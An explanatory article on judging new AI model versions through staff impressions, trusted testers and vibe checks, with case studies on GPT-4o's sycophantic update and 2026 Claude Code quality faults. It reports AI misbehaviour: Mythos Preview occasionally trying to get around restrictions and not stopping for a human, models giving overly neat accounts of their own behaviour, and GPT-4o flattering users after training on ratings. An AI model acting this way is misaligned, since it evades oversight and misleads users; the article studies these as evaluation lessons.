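# Judging new AI model versions quickly with staff feedback and a small group of trusted testers

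## What quick hands-on testing of a new model is

Companies that develop AI models train many versions of each one and have to choose which to release. They base the choice partly on scores from fixed sets of tasks, safety tests, and trials with a small share of users. They also ask people to use the new version for a while and say how it seems to them. This takes hours, while other methods can take weeks, and people who use a model freely run into problems nobody had thought to measure. But a language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a tester can easily see a difference between versions where there is none.

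Suppose a team working on a coding assistant gets a new version of its model at nine in the morning and must decide by evening whether to keep it or return to the old one. The automated tests look about the same as before, so the team asks five colleagues who have used the new version all day what they think. Two like it better, one says it gives up on long jobs, one finds it curt, and the fifth has noticed nothing. Five is a realistic number. Cat Wu, head of product for Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, advises finding five trusted users who can describe a model's quality precisely, according to *Cat Wu on AI Product*, a third-party summary of a 2026 interview with her. The team still has to decide how much weight to give its five colleagues' opinions.

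### The terms

A *model version* is a particular trained state of a model, such as a release candidate or an update to a model already in use. Versions of the same model can differ a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, reports that nearly all the serious incidents in the company's internal use came from versions earlier than the final one. A tester's report is therefore of little use if it doesn't identify the version tested.

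The *harness* is the software around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the tools, the memory and the settings. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the harness by what each contributes. The model alone keeps no memory between calls and cannot act. The harness runs the loop in which the model reads the state of a task, picks an action and gets the result back. Claude Code is a harness in this sense. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. The five colleagues also evaluated both together, perhaps without realising it.

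*Hands-on testing* means judging a model by using it and reading its output, without a fixed test set or scoring rule. People at AI companies informally call this a *vibe check* when they do it before a release. The tester forms an *impression*, an unmeasured judgement that the model is better, worse or different in some respect, such as "it gives up on long jobs". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the practice as one in which evaluators adapt both the inputs they test and the criteria by which they judge the outputs. One tester might give the model a tangled bug and check whether the fix works, while another asks for an explanation and judges whether it is readable. This freedom helps testers find things nobody expected, but it also makes their verdicts hard to compare.

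Much of this testing happens through *dogfooding*, in which a company uses its own unreleased product for daily work. The engineers in the example used the new version to fix the day's bugs because it was the one they had, and they may not have set out to test anything.

Other methods give the team more control. An *offline evaluation* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run before users see the model. For example, a team might use 200 programming problems with automatic checks that pass or fail each solution. In an *A/B test*, a company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their ratings or behaviour. In a *blind comparison*, people judge outputs without knowing which version produced them. The team could run one that same afternoon by showing colleagues unlabelled pairs of answers in random order.

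### Where it sits in a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company runs before releasing a new model version. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The checks are offline evaluations, spot checks by internal experts ("vibe checks"), safety evaluations, and small A/B tests, which come once the company already believes the version is an improvement. The spot checkers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI says their work involves "an element of judgment and taste".

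| Check | What a team learns from it | What it tends to miss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Anything for which nobody wrote a task | Short enough to repeat at every code change, once the tasks exist |
| Spot checks by internal experts | Tone, respectfulness, odd habits, fit with the company's principles | How common a problem is, and how it looks to people unlike the testers | Hours to days |
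| Safety evaluations | Resistance to malicious users, answers on suicide or health, severe risks such as help with bioweapons | Everyday annoyances, and rare behaviour in long sessions | A day for a rough check, hundreds of expert hours for a full one |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among real users | The reasons behind the numbers | Days or weeks |

OpenAI's list does not include durations. The durations in the table come from the two Anthropic documents, except the "hours to days" for spot checks, which is an estimate.

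Staff use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview revealed problems that quick testing had missed. Before giving staff wide access to the first usable version, the company held it back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick safety assessments in parallel. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the version went into internal use on February 24, 2026. Anthropic later acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use by staff. Its automated auditor had trouble imitating very long working sessions, the worst behaviour was rare, and a small test group could not supply the variety of situations that a whole company does. Staff also reported lesser problems, which a team can write tests for only after someone notices them. The model tended to wind conversations down before the user was ready, and its technical writing was so dense that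 even specialists struggled with it.

### Why output varies when nothing has changed

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unlikely token early on can change the rest of the answer, because the model continues from the text already there.

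Developers can turn the randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software take the most probable token every time. The answers still differ, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how the chip divides up its sums. The same request can therefore yield slightly different probabilities at different times and, where two tokens were nearly tied, a different word.

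Such differences build up in agents that work through many steps. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on 500 real software problems, repeating each set-up ten times. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not shrink the spread. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

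The effect is much larger on individual tasks, which is how a tester sees them. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. It therefore solved about 37% of the problems on some attempts but not on others. Someone who tried one of those problems on two consecutive days could easily have concluded that the company had changed the model in between.

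Stronger models are more consistent, but their results still vary between runs. Wiedmann and colleagues, using the newer Qwen3.5 models, gave an agent four scientific tasks with time limits of 5 to 20 minutes and ran every configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished on some runs but not others. The share was 18% for a multiple-choice astronomy quiz and 72% for predicting how RNA molecules fold. Two colleagues who use a model for different kinds of work can therefore see very different amounts of variation between runs.

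They also write different prompts. Wording probably matters less than people used to think. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity to phrasing came from rigid scoring that rejected correct answers in unexpected words, a mistake a human reader is unlikely to make. The information in a prompt can matter more. Wiedmann and colleagues gave their agent anything from a bare task description to a full recipe, and this affected the results more than the choice between a small and a large model. When Itzhak and colleagues rewrote coding problems as a beginner might pose them, one model's share of wins over a rival rose from 3% to 77%, while neutral rewording raised it only to 6%. AI judges playing the part of the beginner picked the winners, so the size of the effect among real beginners is uncertain. Still, two careful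 testers could probably prefer different versions and both be reporting accurately.

### What counts as a real change

A *real change* is a difference in a model's behaviour that persists when someone reruns the same tasks under the same harness and settings. Let P(y | t, h, v) be the probability that version v, running in harness h, gives output y on task t. Each answer a tester reads is a single draw from this distribution, so a difference between two answers does not by itself establish a real change. Two versions really differ on a task if their distributions differ while t and h stay the same.

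The colleague's remark about long jobs does not establish whether behaviour changed, whether the model or the harness caused any change, or whether it matters to users.

To test whether behaviour changed, the team can run the colleague's long job several times on the old set-up and several times on the new one, and count how often each gives up. If both give up about equally often, the colleague probably just had an unlucky run.

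Even a clear difference in the counts can have a cause other than the model. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of its replies. For people who had stayed on the same model, the product had got worse because the harness h had changed, while the model version v was the same.

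The obvious way to find the cause is to swap one part at a time, though sometimes a combination of parts is responsible. Anthropic found that staff who used Mythos Preview interactively sometimes thought it too slow to be of much value, whereas harnesses that let it run alone for hours brought out its abilities far better. The company also adjusts Claude Code to each new model before release. A new version may look worse than it is if testers try it in a harness tuned for its predecessor.

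Whether a change matters to users is partly a question of values, and a large difference can be trivial. When Anthropic had pairs of copies of the same model chat with each other for 30 turns, Claude Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation and Claude Opus 4.5 used 0.2. Few customers will ever be affected by this difference. A small difference can also matter a lot. When Anthropic reduced the model's reasoning in Claude Code, its internal tests showed that the model became slightly less intelligent but much faster, which looked like a fair trade. The company had detected the loss of quality but misjudged how much users would mind, and it reversed the change after about a month.

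### Suggesting and deciding

A team can use an impression to get ideas about what to look for, or to help decide whether to release a version. The two uses require different evidence.

One person's remark is enough to suggest something to test, provided it is specific enough to check. The tester's track record hardly matters at this stage. A wrong remark wastes about an hour of reruns, while a correct one can become a permanent test. Anthropic advises teams to build their first offline evaluations from failures that they or their users have run into, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks a good start.

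A release decision applies to every user, so the team needs to know that the change is real, roughly how large it is, and whom it affects. A few people can seldom establish this in a day unless the change is large. But a team can reasonably hold a version back on weaker evidence than it would need to say the version is worse, because delay often does little harm, while a bad release can do harm before anyone reverses it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.

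The team with the evening deadline only has to decide whether to continue with a candidate for another day. That is a smaller decision than a release and easy to undo, so a mixed verdict from five colleagues is enough, as long as somebody reruns the long jobs overnight. The same verdict would be weak evidence for giving the version to customers.

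## How AI companies collect quick feedback from staff and trusted testers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how they gather quick opinions on new models, in launch posts, safety documents, and podcast appearances and conference talks by their staff. These accounts are good evidence of what the companies try to do and the kind of remarks their testers make, but weaker evidence of how well these methods work, because the companies chose the examples and gave few figures.

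### Anthropic's handful of articulate people

Cat Wu gave the fullest account in April 2026 on Lenny's Podcast, a show for product managers. StationLM's *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else* (2026) is a transcript of the episode. Software produced the transcript, which has errors such as "Kat" for her name and "Cloud Code" for her product, so quotations from it may be a word or two off.

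When the host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked how a product manager learns what the current models can and can't do, Wu recommended spending a lot of time with the model, writing about ten good evaluations, and finding the users whose feedback they trust most. She said a few people are usually "much better than others at articulating" why a model, or a model in a particular harness, is good. Many people will offer feedback, but she doesn't consider them all equally qualified. In her view, the way to get feedback very fast is to find about five people who are well qualified to give it.

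Articulate testers save time because if somebody reports only that the model "feels worse", a colleague has to interview them before anyone can act. Wu gives an example of a more useful complaint from Claude Code's early days. When users asked for a change that affected 20 places in a program, the model would change five and stop. The team gave it a to-do list to work through, and it then changed all 20. Wu mentions accurate feedback and articulate people almost together, but a person can describe very precisely a change in the model that never happened.

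When Rachitsky asked for names, Wu named the Claude Code team and a colleague called Amanda, who shapes Claude's character. Wu thinks Amanda's job is harder than improving the model's coding, because an engineer can verify that code works. She admires Amanda's ability to explain what the character should be and whether a model has it.

That team often has lunch together, and when it has a new model to test, someone asks everyone at the table, "what is your vibe on the model?" Wu calls this one of the fastest ways to get feedback. She quotes short answers, such as that the model doesn't fully explain its thinking or is too abrupt. Another answer is that it writes a lot of memories (notes it saves for later use), but nobody is sure they are any good. People also say that they like how it tests its own work, or that it doesn't test it enough.

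According to Wu, the team uses the remarks to decide which data to look at next for "a larger pattern". The remarks are not votes on a release. Anthropic has plenty of data but finds it hard to extract insights from them, so a remark about memories gives the team a place to start, such as checking how many the model writes in a session and whether it ever uses them.

The lunches seem well designed for that purpose, but they would be a poor way to count opinions. People answer aloud in front of their colleagues, so someone who had no view on the model's tone may form one after hearing a colleague call it "too abrupt". They also all build the same coding tool, so they will probably notice quickly if the model skips its tests, but may never notice if it has become worse at an unrelated task such as writing condolence letters.

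Wu also questions the model itself. If it changes a web page and runs the tests but never opens the page, she asks it why. It might answer that something in the system prompt was confusing, or that it had left the checking to a second agent and hadn't looked at the result. Lenny's Newsletter lists this as her "most underrated AI skill" on its page for the episode. The answers, like the remarks at lunch, are best treated as leads. Anthropic warns in the Mythos Preview system card that the model, like many before it, tends to give overly neat explanations of its own behaviour. A team can test such an explanation fairly easily by rewording the supposedly confusing line and running the task again several times.

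### OpenAI's model designers

Whereas Wu looks for testers who can explain what they notice, OpenAI relies on experienced model designers who have "internalized" the Model Spec. These designers spend "significant time" with each new model before launch and ask whether its replies feel helpful and respectful and fit the Model Spec's values. OpenAI calls this a human sanity check, meant to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss.

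A designer who knows the rules can object to an answer for breaking one that an ordinary user has never heard of, even if the designer enjoyed reading it. But people who have spent years deciding how a model should behave may read its answers with the designers' intentions in mind, so Wu's testers may be better at noticing an annoyance that no rule covers. A company could easily use both kinds of people, and Anthropic in effect does, since Amanda's job resembles that of OpenAI's designers.

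OpenAI also announced in May 2025 that it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which users who want to give direct feedback can opt in to try a model before launch. This would bring in feedback from people who didn't build the model, though people who volunteer to test unfinished software are probably keener and more experienced than most ChatGPT users.

### Shipping to employees first

Wu discussed the subject again in July 2026, when the software developer Simon Willison interviewed her and her colleague Thariq Shihipar on stage. Willison published an edited transcript, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic calls dogfooding "ant fooding". It gives its products to all its employees and some early customers before anyone else. Wu likes those customers' feedback to be honest, "the more brutal the better". A new feature has to reach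 a set number of active users inside the company, and keep enough of them, before its public release.

This rule relies on what people do, and it can correct a confident person's taste. Wu's example is remote control, a feature that lets people operate a Claude Code session on their laptop from their phone. She didn't see the point of it, because she starts such tasks on the phone and runs them in the cloud. The feature might not exist if her opinion had settled the matter. After the release, many users told her that every night they plugged in the laptop, locked the screen and carried on from the couch.

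The rule applies to features, though, and would work less well for model versions. Employees can ignore a feature they dislike, but if all their tools switch to a new model, they will probably keep using it because they have to get their work done. The company would then learn little from continued use and would have to ask people what they think.

When Willison asked how anyone can quickly come to trust a new model, Wu answered that the team runs all its evaluations on each new model to make sure it beats the old one. She didn't mention the five people or the lunches. The team also ranks users' complaints and writes new evaluations for them one by one. Users dislike it, for example, when Claude Code tells them it is time to go to sleep, or finishes two of the five parts of a job and asks whether to continue. Asked about changes to the system prompt, Wu said that the team is not completely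 confident that a tweak improves the output. Her two interviews suggest that Anthropic finds problems through conversation and then uses evaluations to keep them from coming back.

Feedback also influences future models. Alex Albert, a research product manager at Anthropic, says his team decides what a model should be good at before training begins, according to Behind the Craft's summary of a May interview, *Inside How Anthropic Is Building the Next Claude* (2026). The ideas come from talking to business customers and from employees who hit roadblocks in their own work. For example, an employee's complaint that the model can't handle a certain kind of spreadsheet may come too late to affect the current version but still influence the next one.

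Albert also has to consider how one model will behave in several products, because Claude Code and Cowork (Anthropic's tool for office work) are different harnesses. A tester who reports a fault should name both the product and the model version.

### What staff may use, and when

Staff feedback depends on access to unreleased models, which now comes with conditions. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let employees use a version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. The model could act through coding tools inside the company's own systems, sometimes in a mode that asks for permission less often. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models that Anthropic worried about the damage a misaligned version could do in those systems, so it held back wider access for 24 hours. During that time, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it in agentic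 tools such as Claude Code.

As a substitute for staff use, one of the quick tests in those 24 hours ran the new model on a week of real prompts that employees had given to coding agents, and the team monitored what it did. This reproduces much of the variety of real work without giving the model to everyone, but it can't reproduce employees' reactions, because nobody is waiting for the answers. Security specialists also tried to get the model to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company, and it refused. The team condensed the results into a single recommendation, which Anthropic's research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. The company plans to repeat the exercise for future models.

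OpenAI also treats staff use as a stage with its own safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely.

Holding a model back from most staff slows feedback somewhat. A team that used to hear from the whole company on the first day may now hear from only a few people, and they may be security specialists who use the model in unusual ways. However, monitoring catches problems that testers wouldn't mention in casual feedback. Anthropic's automated monitoring found that Mythos Preview and its earlier versions tried to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, so an employee could use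 the model for months without seeing it happen. The clear theme in the feedback employees volunteered about the final version was a milder form of the same fault, in which the model kept trying to finish a task when it should have stopped and waited for a human.

### Customers with early access

Some trusted testers work for other companies. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four customers tested Claude Opus 4.6 in the days before its release: Harvey, which makes software for lawyers; the app-building services bolt.new and Lovable; and the e-commerce company Shopify. They received "pre-production research models", and Anthropic says their assessments directly shape the version it ships. The customers may therefore have judged a slightly different version from the one the public got.

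The testers' methods varied. Harvey brought in experienced lawyers and also ran BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks, on which the model scored 90.2%. Lovable ran its benchmarks while engineers booked time for "vibe checks," in which they built apps to find where the model was strong and where it broke. At bolt.new, the testers opened a dedicated channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, but kept their early impressions to themselves to avoid biasing each other. By the end of the first day, they had a shared document full of test apps and specific observations.

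Anthropic reports vivid results, but several of them are weak evidence. One of Harvey's lawyers ran a single query and found the output "smart and analytical, like it's actually thinking". The benchmark score is much better evidence for the same conclusion than one answer. Alexandre Pesant, Lovable's engineering lead, tried the new model on a side project about subway routes where earlier models had stalled, and it got further. Returning to the same problem with every model is a good habit, but he had also set the model's effort to the maximum, which may explain part of the difference.

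All four customers began with their hardest problems, which makes almost any new version look good. Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of bug half the time. Its users collect the bugs it failed to fix and try them on a "new" version that is actually the same model. It fixes half of them, and the users report that the new version solves problems the old one couldn't.

A developer at bolt.new had a bug that the previous model had failed to fix in more than five attempts, and Opus 4.6 diagnosed it on the first try. Five failures are stronger evidence than one, but they can still be bad luck. A model with a 50% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, but with a 20% chance it would do so about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A company with a long list of stubborn bugs will have some that the old model could fix one time in five. Giving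 the old version a few more tries on the same day helps to show whether its earlier failures were bad luck. In this case the diagnosis was also specific enough to check, since it identified eight searches running at once and some queries bypassing a rate limit.

These customers probably have few reasons to be kind in private. They want to offer the new model to their own users on launch day, so any fault they keep quiet about will soon be their own problem. Early access also gives them some influence, which is a good reason to complain. Paulo Arruda, an engineer at Shopify, calls his team "partners in development" and says that Anthropic listens when they identify a problem. But these customers will ask for what suits their own products, and another company might need something else.

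Public praise is different because Anthropic chooses what to print and the customer gets publicity from it. The company writes that not all the feedback was glowing but quotes none of the criticism. It describes one stubborn bug, but bolt.new's head of marketing, whom it quotes, refers to "bugs" and says the failed attempts were with "previous models". The launch post for Claude Fable 5, a later model, has a similar section of early feedback from customers who ran their own tests.

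Ben Lafferty, another Shopify engineer, made what may be the article's most informative remark. He said this was one of the first early-access periods in which he hadn't had substantial feedback to give. He evidently had some before, so his lack of substantial feedback this time means more than a newcomer's enthusiasm would.

### "High-taste testers"

On February 17, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted that trying GPT-4.5 had been "much more of a 'feel the AGI' moment among high-taste testers" than he expected. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI as capable as people in all areas. The technology news site BGR quoted the post and pointed out that in January he had told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Altman didn't say who the testers were, how many there were or what they had tried.

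In *Becoming a High Taste Tester*, the writer swyx says AI companies use the term "high taste testers" for influencers who often judge new models because they can test them in creative ways. His examples of tests include personal benchmarks, jokes, reviews of new products, and a request to "create the fanciest todo-list app". Such tests reveal some things that standard exams miss. He thinks the status is somewhat valuable and can partly be learned from examples.

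Wu's five people and a high-taste tester could be equally perceptive, but they are useful to a company in different ways. The five people give feedback to a team that wants to know what is wrong, while influencers speak to an audience and need the company to invite them again to get the next model early. Early access also lets them publish before their competitors. swyx opens his post by saying he can't yet disclose his specific reason for writing it. The reason may be innocent, but outsiders can't assess a tester's independence without knowing the arrangement. Anyone who publishes a verdict based on early access could state how long they had the model, whether the company could see or approve the text, and whether they received anything else.

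GPT-4.5 is a useful case because other evidence about it appeared when it came out, ten days after Altman's post. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the model's system card that internal testers found it "warm, intuitive, and natural". It also reported that testers had a consistent but modest preference for GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, choosing its answers on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three comparisons. On most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, the new model did worse than o1 and o3-mini, which the company had already released. Fortune (2025) wrote that the launch only highlighted OpenAI's struggle to stay ahead of its competitors.

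The high-taste testers weren't necessarily wrong. They may have spent their time on conversation and writing, where OpenAI's own testers also saw improvement. But readers of Altman's post could easily think the testers' excitement meant a general leap in ability, which the test scores don't support.

OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for seven days and shared some internal results. Some customers get about the same amount of time. METR ran quick experiments and found that the model's performance fell between that of GPT-4o and o1, in line with OpenAI's figures. METR's findings are easier to interpret than the high-taste testers' because METR used defined tasks and OpenAI stated the conditions, but they concern a version that the public never received.

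### How the feedback travels

Staff and trusted testers can give feedback in conversation, in a shared chat channel, through a report sent from inside the product, or with a tool that shows two answers side by side. The channel affects how soon the feedback arrives, how much it contains, and whether the testers influenced each other. The companies have not published measurements, so the entries in this table are judgements based on how each channel works.

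| Channel | Speed | Detail | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people in person | Minutes | High, because the questioner can follow up | Low if others are listening |
| Shared chat channel | Minutes to a day | Uneven, though others can add similar cases | Low once the first opinion is up |
| Report from inside the product | Immediate for the user, slower for whoever reads it | High if the conversation comes with it, very low for a bare thumbs-down | High, because users rarely see each other's reports |
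| Side-by-side comparison | Hours to days | Low, often just a preference | High if testers judge alone and don't know which version is which |

A shared channel is convenient and leaves a written record. Wu describes Slack as close to being Anthropic's operating system. The company gave Mythos Preview access to Slack discussions about the model and asked it to describe its own patterns of behaviour. Separate copies gave consistent descriptions, according to which the model held to its positions more than earlier ones did and often used the word "wedge" and British-style spellings. The copies had all read the same posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. If one popular message had started the talk about "wedge", every copy would have found it. Anthropic published this summary with other staff observations in a section called "Impressions", and asked readers to treat them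 as illustrations and not as evidence for or against its formal evaluations.

Reports sent from inside a product take longer to read than casual remarks but contain far more information. Claude Code, for example, has a command that lets users send Anthropic a comment together with the conversation. The company also collects its own employees' reports of problems. To illustrate Mythos Preview's limits, it had Claude search these reports and summarise the best examples, which people then checked. In one, an employee had asked for a tutorial on computer chips and caught four factual errors over 38 turns, despite twice asking the model to check its facts. In conversation, the employee would probably have said only that the model doesn't check its facts. The record also showed that the model could usually find the right answer as soon as the employee questioned a claim, so the fault lay in its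 failure to check before writing, a finding that is much more useful to someone working on the next version.

People may interpret the same question in a short survey differently. Anthropic asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said yes, and four gave it a 50% chance after three more months of work on the harness. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with the previous model. A discussion would have made the answers more comparable, but it would also have let the interviewer, an Anthropic employee who may well have a view, influence the answers.

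A small team can avoid most of this trade-off by collecting opinions in the right order. Each tester writes down what they noticed, along with the model version, the product and an example, before reading anyone else's comments, and then the group talks. bolt.new did something close to this when its testers kept quiet at first and pooled their observations by the end of the day. This delayed discussion by a few hours, but the team could still ask follow-up questions the same evening.

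## Incidents in which impressions and measurements disagreed

OpenAI and Anthropic have described several cases in which people felt that a model had changed while the company's tests showed nothing wrong. In most cases people were right that the model had changed, but they were worse at identifying the fault, and almost nobody could say how large it was. Journalists' reporting is a useful check on the companies' accounts.

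### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Reward signals are used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, to score the model's answers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people and agree with them at the expense of honesty.

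*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose a new version of ChatGPT. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Its offline evaluations also looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

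The A/B test had a less obvious weakness. It counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the training had just begun to reward the model for earning them, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well in the test because of the flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users may enjoy compliments at first but tire of them within days, which an immediate rating doesn't capture.

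Some of the expert testers indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The people deciding on the release had to weigh good scores and happy users against a vague unease that might only have been dislike of an unfamiliar style, and they released the update.

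Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its account and the employees' could both be true if the discussion never became a formal objection to this release. The employees were speaking months later, when they knew the outcome, and may have remembered the warning as clearer than it was, but OpenAI also looks better if the warning was vague.

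The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about unearned flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version, called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI didn't return to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Testers usually compare a new version with the one they are used to, and OpenAI's testers had presumably been using GG for about a month. They would have noticed only the flattery that HH added, which may be why HH seemed only slightly off. A model could pass many such comparisons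 while getting a little worse with every update.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat problems of personality, reliability and honesty as possible reasons to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would give spot checks more weight in final decisions. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. Giving testers more weight could catch a fault nobody has thought of, but it will also hold back some good versions.

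OpenAI hasn't said how often the testers had been uneasy about earlier versions, so it is hard to judge how much more weight they deserve. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. The testers' comment in April that HH felt slightly off was a strong warning if they had said this only about HH, but almost uninformative if they had said it about every update.

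### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Users began complaining about Claude Code in early March 2026. Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, saying it had found three faults in the harness.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because on high the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible selector to remind them that they could raise the effort, but most people left it on medium. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

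The second fault was a bug. Claude normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation history so that it can later see why it made each edit. Claude Code also keeps a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes each new message cheaper to process and expires when the user is inactive. On March 26, Anthropic released a change to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour, when the cache would have expired anyway. The program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model continued to work with less and less memory of the reasons for its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

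The third fault began on April 16 with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the model's code worse. Anthropic removed it on April 20.

These faults affected different people at different times. Someone who finished each job in one sitting would never have encountered the bug, while a colleague who resumed the same session after a long lunch could have encountered it every afternoon. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

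Many of the staff were using a build of Claude Code meant for testing new features rather than the public one. A message-queuing experiment that ran only inside the company also made the bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public build. The faulty code had already passed several human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and trial use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

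Offline evaluations were also unlikely to catch the bug, since an automated task seldom pauses for an hour. The length limit was easier to test, and Anthropic tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline. It found the harm only during the investigation, when it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

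That drop would be modest evidence on its own. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of an identical set-up can differ by as much. A company that runs many evaluations should also expect one to dip by chance. The drop was similar on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and Anthropic didn't need certainty to delete a sentence from a prompt.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the model's weights had not changed, and much of the public dispute came from treating the model and the product as the same thing. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, posted a detailed complaint based on her own session logs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked her but disputed her main conclusion. He pointed to the lower default effort, which users could raise, and to a change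 that hid the model's reasoning without affecting it. According to VentureBeat, he replied "This is false" to a claim that Anthropic had secretly "nerfed" (weakened) Claude Code.

The company had announced the lower default, as Cherny said, but users were right that they were getting worse results. The newsletter AI Snake Oil had described the same misunderstanding in 2023, during a dispute about whether GPT-4 was declining. It explained that a model can keep an ability but change its behaviour, so that people need new prompts to bring the ability out, which is "little comfort to a frustrated ChatGPT user".

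Anthropic's public replies also lagged behind its engineers' work. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) appeared on April 16, six days after the company fixed the bug. When Axios asked about the complaints, Anthropic referred it to a March 6 post in which Cherny explained how to change the effort setting. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that some users felt "gaslit". Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at another AI company, wrote that the dismissals made people question the quality of their own work. People who think they are imagining a problem will probably stop reporting it, and Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples allowed it to find the faults.

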